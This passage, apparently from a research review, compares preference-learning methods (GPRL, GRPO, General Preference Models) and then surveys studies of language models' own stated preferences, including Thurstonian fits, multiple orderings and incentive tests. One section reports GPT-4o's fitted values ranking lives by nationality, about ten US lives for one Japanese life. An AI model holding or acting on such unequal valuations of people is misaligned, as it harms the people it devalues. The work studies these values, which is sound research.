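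The baseline was GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model. GRPO is an existing method that also trains on groups of fresh responses. Both preference models learned from the same dataset, and all training started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows AlpacaEval results for GPO and GPRL after three rounds or passes.

| Training method and size of preference model | Preference model | Wins, corrected for length | Wins, uncorrected | Length compared with Bradley-Terry |
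|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPO, 2 billion | Bradley-Terry | 42.2% | 44.2% | |
| GPO, 2 billion | General | 37.7% | 48.3% | 20% longer |
| GPO, 8 billion | Bradley-Terry | 40.4% | 38.6% | |
| GPO, 8 billion | General | 39.0% | 41.5% | 65% longer |
| GRPO, 8 billion | Bradley-Terry | 41.9% | 40.5% | |
| GPRL, 8 billion | General | 56.5% | 48.3% | 15% shorter |

GPRL also scored higher than GRPO on MT-Bench, a test of conversations (8.33 against 7.69 out of 10), and on WildBench, which uses real requests (38.0 against 35.4 out of 100). On Arena-Hard v2, GPRL won 1.3% of comparisons and GRPO won 0.8%, but both scores are too close to zero to mean much. In separate runs, GPRL raised the corrected AlpacaEval score of a stronger model, Gemma-2-9B-it, from 51.1% to 74.3%, but these runs had no matching Bradley-Terry baseline.

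### A different meaning of risk

Suppose one response wins 60% of the time against every opposing response, and another wins 90% of the time against half of them and 30% against the rest. Both average 60%, so Nash learning treats them as equally good. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with a risk measure that gives bad cases more weight. For example, a measure that averages only the worst half of cases rates the first response at 60% and the second at 30%.

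"Risk" here describes the training objective, and developers choose how cautious to make it. The raters still compare two fixed texts, so the method doesn't reveal how the raters feel about uncertain outcomes. Tung and colleagues' simulated robot, by contrast, learned its users' attitudes to risk from their choices.

With a risk measure, the two players' values generally no longer add up to a constant. Horwitz and colleagues prove that the game still has a single equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy, so developers can keep training one model against itself. They report that their risk-adjusted models were preferred more often on safety, with no statistically significant drop in the overall win rate.

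### Cost

A network that reads two responses together has to process every pair, whereas a reward model reads each response once. For eight responses, that means 28 runs instead of eight. The order of the two responses can also affect the network's answer, so a careful developer would run each pair in both orders.

The General Preference Model avoids most of this computation, because it also processes each response once, and comparing the two resulting lists of coordinates adds very little. The order of the responses can't affect its prediction. Training also needs only one policy, because both players can use the same one.

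### Do the gains come from cycles?

A more flexible preference model could help even if nobody's preferences were cyclic. RewardBench results can't demonstrate a benefit from representing cycles, because the benchmark has only two responses per prompt, so a perfect reward model could get every comparison right. The General Preference Model's lead fell from 7.4 points to 1.3 with the larger network, which suggests that the extra coordinates mainly helped a weak network.

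GPRL's lead over GRPO on AlpacaEval is harder to explain, because it combines several changes. Umer and colleagues tested them separately:

| Version of GPRL | Wins, corrected for length |
|---|---|
| Full method, with three pairs of coordinates | 56.5% |
| Without the monitor | 52.8% |
| All coordinates rescaled together | 52.3% |
| Two pairs of coordinates | 51.9% |
| One pair of coordinates | 44.2% |

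The paper treats the version with one pair of coordinates as equivalent to a single score. But its embeddings all have length 1, so one pair places the responses on a circle, which can represent a simple cycle of preferences. That version beat GRPO by only 2.3 points. The lead grew by another 12.3 points with the extra coordinates, which also allow the separate rescaling and the monitor to have an effect. Developers could use the rescaling and the monitor with several ordinary scores per response, none of which could represent a cycle.

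The GPO results support the same conclusion, since the General Preference Model didn't improve corrected win rates there. Averaging in GPO might remove the structure that GPRL keeps and so hide a benefit from cycles, but neither paper measures how often its model's learned preferences are cyclic.

### What a mixture leaves out

Without a penalty, every response in the equilibrium mixture wins exactly half its comparisons with the mixture. These win rates don't show which response is best, or whether any of them is good. Three terrible answers that beat each other in a cycle would give the same policy as three excellent ones with the same win rates against each other.

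Reward scores don't completely solve this problem, because the highest-scoring response can still be bad. But a reward model can at least rank responses, which a preference model can't do when preferences are cyclic. With either kind of model, a developer could compare responses with a fixed answer of known quality.

Munos and colleagues see the mixture as an advantage when people disagree. Suppose 32% of raters prefer B to A, 34% prefer A to C and 34% prefer C to B, and each group is indifferent between the other pairs. With a weak penalty, RLHF always produces A. If the shares change to 34%, 33% and 33%, it always produces B. The equilibrium mixture changes only slightly, from 34% A, 34% B and 32% C to 33% A, 33% B and 34% C.

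This makes the policy more stable, but it doesn't match responses to the people who like them. Someone who prefers B to A still gets A a third of the time. A mixture can also leave out popular responses. In a four-response example from Liu, Long and colleagues, two thirds of people prefer D to A, yet the equilibrium produces A a third of the time and never produces D.

### Comparisons that would isolate the benefit

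To separate the effect of representing cyclic preferences from the effect of a more flexible model, researchers could train two preference models with the same network, data and number of coordinates. One would always compute the strength of a preference as the difference between two total scores, which rules out cycles, while the other could represent them. Researchers would then use each to train a language model, with the same rescaling and monitoring.

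Another experiment would keep the same preference model and change only the training goal, with one policy trained towards the equilibrium and another trained to beat a varied but fixed set of opponents. AlpacaEval isn't enough to judge the result, because it measures wins against a single opponent. To test whether a policy is hard to beat, researchers would have to train new opponents specifically to beat it.

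Human judges would be better than AI judges for both experiments, because AI judges can produce cycles that people don't share. Having the same people compare the same responses more than once, as in Birnbaum's experiments, would show which prompts produce stable cycles and which produce only noise. If dropping transitivity helps because people's preferences are cyclic, the gain should be largest on prompts with stable cycles. If the gain is just as large on the other prompts, it has a different cause.

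## Do language models' own choices fit a single scale of value?

Researchers also use pairwise choices to measure what language models themselves prefer. "Preference" here means a pattern in a model's answers and doesn't imply that the model wants anything. If the answers fit a single scale, developers can use it to look for values nobody meant to train into the model, such as ranking some people's lives above others'.

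### How to ask a model what it prefers

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method from research on people. Each prompt describes two outcomes, labelled A and B, followed by the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model must answer with one letter. The 500 outcomes range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Most have no amount that could go into a utility curve.

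A model's answers can vary because it samples words partly at random, so the researchers asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the two outcomes, because models sometimes choose a letter regardless of which outcome it labels. For example, when GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever one was labelled A. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000.

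Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a model answers "A" in both orders when it is indifferent between the options, and they average the two orders so that these answers count as a 50–50 split. They point out that averaging made the fitted values better at predicting held-out choices, but this is weak support for their conclusion, since averaging would remove a letter bias whatever its cause. The car example is better evidence, because the bias disappears when one option is clearly worth more.

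In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) used a complete design, asking GPT-5.1 to compare all 10,296 possible pairs of 144 teaching scenarios ten times each, five times in each order. Mazeika and colleagues had 500 outcomes, which form 124,750 pairs, so they asked about only some of them. They started with random pairs, fitted the model, and then chose new pairs whose fitted values were close or whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons.

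They fitted a Thurstonian model in which each outcome has its own average value μ and its own spread σ. The chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given point. This is Thurstone's law with uncorrelated fluctuations. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a simpler version, which gives all 500 of its items the same spread.

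### Fewer cycles in more capable models

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models, from very small ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam. More capable models answered more decisively, and the fitted values predicted their choices better. The researchers also calculated the probability of a preference cycle among three randomly drawn outcomes, and it fell below 1% for the largest models.

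The low rate of cycles is strong evidence of an overall order. Random answers would produce cycles in 25% of triples, and so would firm but arbitrary preferences on every pair. The rate is weaker evidence about outcomes of similar value, because three outcomes drawn from such a varied list usually differ widely in value.

Part of the improvement may also come from greater decisiveness. If a model follows Bradley-Terry and chooses A over B and B over C 60% of the time each, single answers to the three pairwise questions form a cycle in 22% of rounds. If it makes each of those two choices 99% of the time, they form a cycle in only 0.02% of rounds, even though the model ranks the options in the same order.

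The fitted values for GPT-4o changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them or used different labels. A linear formula could also predict the values from a model's internal activity, and its predictions were more accurate for larger models. This suggests that the models compute something like a value for each outcome before comparing outcomes, although a formula that predicts the values might not describe how the model chooses.

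### Lotteries and exchange rates

The researchers also offered lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They estimated a lottery's value from the model's choices, as for any other outcome, and compared it with the probability-weighted average value of its prizes. The two values were closer in more capable models. The same was true of implicit lotteries, where the prompt gives no probabilities. For example, the value of "a Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" roughly matched the average value of wins by individual candidates.

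Agreement is automatic in the standard gamble, which uses lotteries to define the values, but not here, where the values come from how consistently the model chooses between outcomes. The test is lenient, though, because a model that values an even lottery anywhere between its two prizes can't be wrong by more than half the gap between them. The average size of the error also doesn't show its direction, so we can't tell from these results whether the models are risk averse.

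To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues brought back a utility curve. They fitted

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

to the value of saving N people from each country, and calculated how many people from one country were worth as much as one from another. By this measure, GPT-4o traded about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

A ratio like this depends heavily on the slope a. If two countries have the same slope, the exchange rate is e raised to the power (gap in b)/a. With a slope of 1, a rate of ten requires a gap of 2.3. If every outcome has a spread of 1, the model chooses one Japanese life over one American life 95% of the time. With a slope of 0.1, the gap is only 0.23, and the model makes that choice 56% of the time. So a tenfold exchange rate can mean that a model strongly favours one nationality, or that it slightly favours one and hardly responds to the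 number of lives.

### Several orderings instead of one

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that a single scale is the wrong description. They tested seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, on four sets of 50 items:

- jokes, where the model picks the funnier one;
- people in the path of a runaway car, from the Moral Machine experiment, where it picks who should be sacrificed;
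- US cities, where it picks the larger population;
- radioactive isotopes, where it picks the longer half-life.

The models compared every pair, under four wordings of the instructions and in both orders. The test then looks for violations of strong stochastic transitivity that sampling noise can't explain:

1. Rank the items by Borda score, which here is an item's average win rate against all the others.
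2. For every three items in that order, measure how far the first item's win rate over the third falls short of the larger of the other two win rates. Average these shortfalls.
3. Find the best-fitting rule that turns a difference in Borda score into a win rate. The rule can have any shape, provided that a larger difference never lowers the win rate and equal scores give 50%.
4. Simulate 1,000 sets of answers from that rule, and check how often their average shortfall is as large as the real one.

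The real shortfalls were significantly larger for nearly every combination of model and task. They remained larger when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time, so changes in wording and order can't fully explain them.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several transitive orders, as some psychologists have proposed for people. At each choice, the model uses ordering k with probability π(k). It then flips a fair coin with probability α(k), and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry scores θ for that ordering:

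P(i over j) = sum over k of π(k) × [α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) × logistic(θ(i, k) − θ(j, k))]

To check that the extra orderings weren't just fitting noise, they held back a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the missing win rates. With up to five orderings, the model usually predicted at least as well as it did with one. The gains were largest for the Moral Machine and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

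The number of orderings is less certain than the gain in prediction. In simulations, the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five. DeepSeek-R1 14B had an estimated 4.9 effective orderings on the Moral Machine, close to the maximum of five that the researchers allowed. They also fitted the orderings to answers pooled across all four wordings and both positions, so some apparent orderings may be responses to the wording or position.

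### Do the two results conflict?

Chawla and colleagues cite the Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* as an example of the approach that their test rejects. But the test assumes the same noise for every item, and that model gives each outcome its own spread. Suppose three outcomes have these values:

| Outcome | Average value | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 4 |

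The formula predicts that the model chooses A over B 92% of the time, B over C 60% and A over C 69%. Strong transitivity requires at least 92% for A over C, so these predictions violate it even though each outcome has one average value and there is no cycle. A violation is therefore evidence against the version with equal spreads, as in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, but not against the version that Mazeika and colleagues fitted.

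With normal distributions, unequal spreads can't produce a cycle, because the outcome with the higher average always wins more than half the time. Other distributions can produce cycles. For example, Birnbaum's gambles X, Y and Z beat one another in a cycle even though each has a single average payoff, and *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* gives a similar example with four dice.

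If the cycle rate refers to single answers, a low rate still limits how badly choices can violate strong transitivity. When three items violate it, the chance that three single answers form a cycle is at least half the shortfall, so a cycle rate below 1% keeps the average shortfall below 2 percentage points. If the rate refers to majority preferences, a low rate sets no such limit, as A, B and C show.

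Most of the shortfalls that Chawla and colleagues found exceeded the level expected from noise by more than 2 points. But their models were smaller than the largest ones in the earlier study, and 50 jokes are much harder to tell apart than a kayak and an asteroid, so both papers could be right about the choices they studied.

The evidence for several orderings is also weaker than the evidence against equal noise. If switching between orderings caused the violations, models with larger shortfalls should usually need more orderings, but the table shows some exceptions.

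| Model and task | Shortfall above that expected from noise (percentage points) | Effective number of orderings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, Moral Machine | 7.8 | 4.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B, half-lives | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B, half-lives | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Moral Machine | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, Moral Machine | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, jokes | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The method found a single ordering in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, but strong transitivity failed in those eight too. Something other than multiple orderings must cause those violations, and unequal noise is an obvious candidate.

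Unequal noise might explain some cases where the method found several orderings. DeepSeek-R1 14B places Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its orderings and 41st in another. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion". It isn't a conflict of values, because city populations have a correct order. A Thurstonian model could represent this confusion by giving Denver a large spread.

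The held-out test doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it compared the mixture only with single orderings that have equal noise. A fair comparison would include the Thurstonian model with a separate spread for each item. For 50 items, that model has 98 free parameters, against 254 for five orderings and 49 for ordinary Bradley-Terry. Stable majority cycles would be evidence for several orderings, since the Thurstonian model's normal distributions can't produce them. GPT-OSS 20B showed one possible cycle. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

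### What averaging can hide

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested transitivity without averaging over prompts. Five models, including GPT-5.2, judged which of two moral violations was worse, across seven principles such as loyalty and fairness. Each model faced 12 sets of comparisons, covering six levels of severity in two presentation orders. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output, so they didn't need to repeat questions.

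| Requirement | Sets that met it, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Majority choices follow one order | 36 |
| At least 90% of choices on every pair follow one order | 8 |
| Probabilities fit some mixture of transitive orders | 13 |

The first figure is better than it looks, because with seven principles, random majorities would follow a single order only 0.24% of the time. But an order can also come from the position of the options. If a model always picks the first option and the principles always appear in the same sequence, its choices form a perfect ranking with no moral content, and reversing the presentation reverses the ranking. This nearly happened in one of Grok's sets, where the top-ranked principle fell to second from last after the options were swapped. Overall, swapping the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

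A Thurstonian model with independent values and a mixture of Bradley-Terry orderings each amount to drawing a transitive order at every choice. Strictly speaking, the 47 sets that are not among the 13 in the last row therefore rule out the models on both sides of the dispute. Some of the 47 may fail the triangle inequality only slightly. A language model that chooses A over B 99% of the time, B over C 99% and A over C 97% fails it by 0.01, although its order is almost fixed.

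When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the majority and mixture tests. Gemini passed the mixture test on average but in none of its individual sets. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from single sets. Averaging the two orders is a sensible way to remove position bias, but a ranking that appears only in the average may not predict what a model will choose on any particular prompt. The models also answered without reasoning first, which may have made their choices less consistent.

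### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

A scale that fits a model's choices might still not affect anything else the model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models, none of them among the most capable. They first fitted Thurstonian values to each model's choices between outcomes of four kinds: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals, and adopting policies. On average, the values predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

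The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese passages. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other. Three AI judges compared the two entries without seeing the promised outcomes. The researchers made 8,400 such comparisons, and repeated the procedure with other changes to the prompt.

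| Change to the prompt | Wins for the changed version, ties excluded | Clear improvement, out of 28 model–task combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% | 0 |
| Strong appeal for effort | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% | not applicable |

The 95% interval for preferred outcomes is 48.7% to 53.6%, so a small effect is possible. The appeal for effort shows that the models could write better and that the judges could tell. Larger gaps in fitted value didn't reliably produce more wins, and letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

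Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences don't act as incentives, and that apparently misaligned ones are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. The results support this for writing quality but are weaker evidence about decisions, where a preference could affect which action a model takes rather than how well it carries it out. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

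Even when values are estimated from decisions, they can depend on the setting. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much weight models gave to a partner's payoff and to the environment, first from standard one-off choices and then from their moves in strategic games. Both weights were larger in the one-off choices, substantially so for the environment. To predict how a model will act in negotiations, a developer would therefore do better to estimate its values from negotiations than from a list of outcomes.
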